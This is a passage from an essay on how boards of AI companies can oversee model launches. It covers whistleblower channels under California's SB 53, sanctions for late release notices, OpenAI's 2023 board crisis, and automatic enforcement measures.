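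A line to directors also lets worried staff report a confidential test result without taking it outside the company. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they were accused of sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation.

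California's SB 53 protects some of these reports. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) entitles anyone who uses a large developer's anonymous channel to monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. But the law protects covered employees who report to "a person with authority over the covered employee" or to a suitable colleague, and a single director may not count as either. A company can remove the doubt by promising the same protection for messages to any director.

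The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law also doesn't protect contractors, whom developers often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the law's stricter duties begin. An employee's own lawsuit would be a bigger deterrent.

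Research on other industries offers some evidence that reporting channels help, although it covers hotlines rather than boards. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1 percent less in total settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The link may not be causal, since well-run companies may simply have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Still, it suggests that a board shouldn't be alarmed if a new channel brings in more complaints, or reassured if it brings in none.

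A channel can also exist in policy but not work. Soltes notes in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that the US Department of Justice hired a specialist to help judge whether companies' compliance programmes work in practice. A board can test its own channel by having the auditor send a harmless trial message and time the reply.

### Sanctions

The penalty should fit the type of breach. If notice is late, the simplest remedy is to postpone the release by the same number of days, so that managers gain nothing from the late notice. If a team misses a notice, its next three launches could require the board's approval. Anyone who deliberately misleads the directors should face discipline, up to dismissal, even if the launch went well.

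Cutting pay can influence the executives who run launches, but it may not affect a chief executive much. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI, and a smaller bonus would matter little to someone who was already wealthy.

Tying pay to the on-time rate could also make the records less accurate. In the invented audit, managers could raise their rate from 75 to 100 percent by reclassifying the two late launches and the missed one as exempt, leaving nine notices due, all on time. Any bonus should therefore depend on the auditor's figures, including the sample of exempt launches.

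A company could publish one line a year on its compliance, such as "12 notices due, 9 on time, 2 late, 1 missed, and 1 wrong exemption in a sample of 10." This would reveal no product secrets and would give investors and regulators a reason to ask what happened. Directors who are reluctant to confront a powerful chief executive may find it easier to approve an auditor's figures for publication, though lawyers will object that publishing them advertises the company's failures.

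### Enforcement after November 2023

A sceptic could say that sanctions are pointless if the board can't remove its chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had a deal to return. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever lost their seats on the board. Directors who remember this will hesitate to threaten a popular chief executive with dismissal.

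The reversal shows that a board's legal power to fire someone can have little effect if employees, investors and partners side with that person. It is weaker evidence about smaller sanctions. The staff were reacting to a sudden dismissal that the directors barely explained, and 700 people seem very unlikely to resign over a two-week delay to a release. The reversal was also incomplete at first, since Woo and Palazzolo report that Altman resumed his board seat only in March 2024, after the WilmerHale investigation.

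A chief executive could still threaten to resign over a small sanction. The threat would be less convincing if the chief executive had already signed a policy that set the penalty, and if the directors could show everyone the log entry and the date of the missing notice. In 2023 the directors apparently had no written rule on launches to cite.

If sanctions are automatic, the board also does not have to vote on them in the middle of a crisis. If a team failed to give notice, the deployment software could block its next release until the committee's chair cleared it. A chief executive could order an engineer to bypass the block, but the order would be recorded and at least one other person would know about it.
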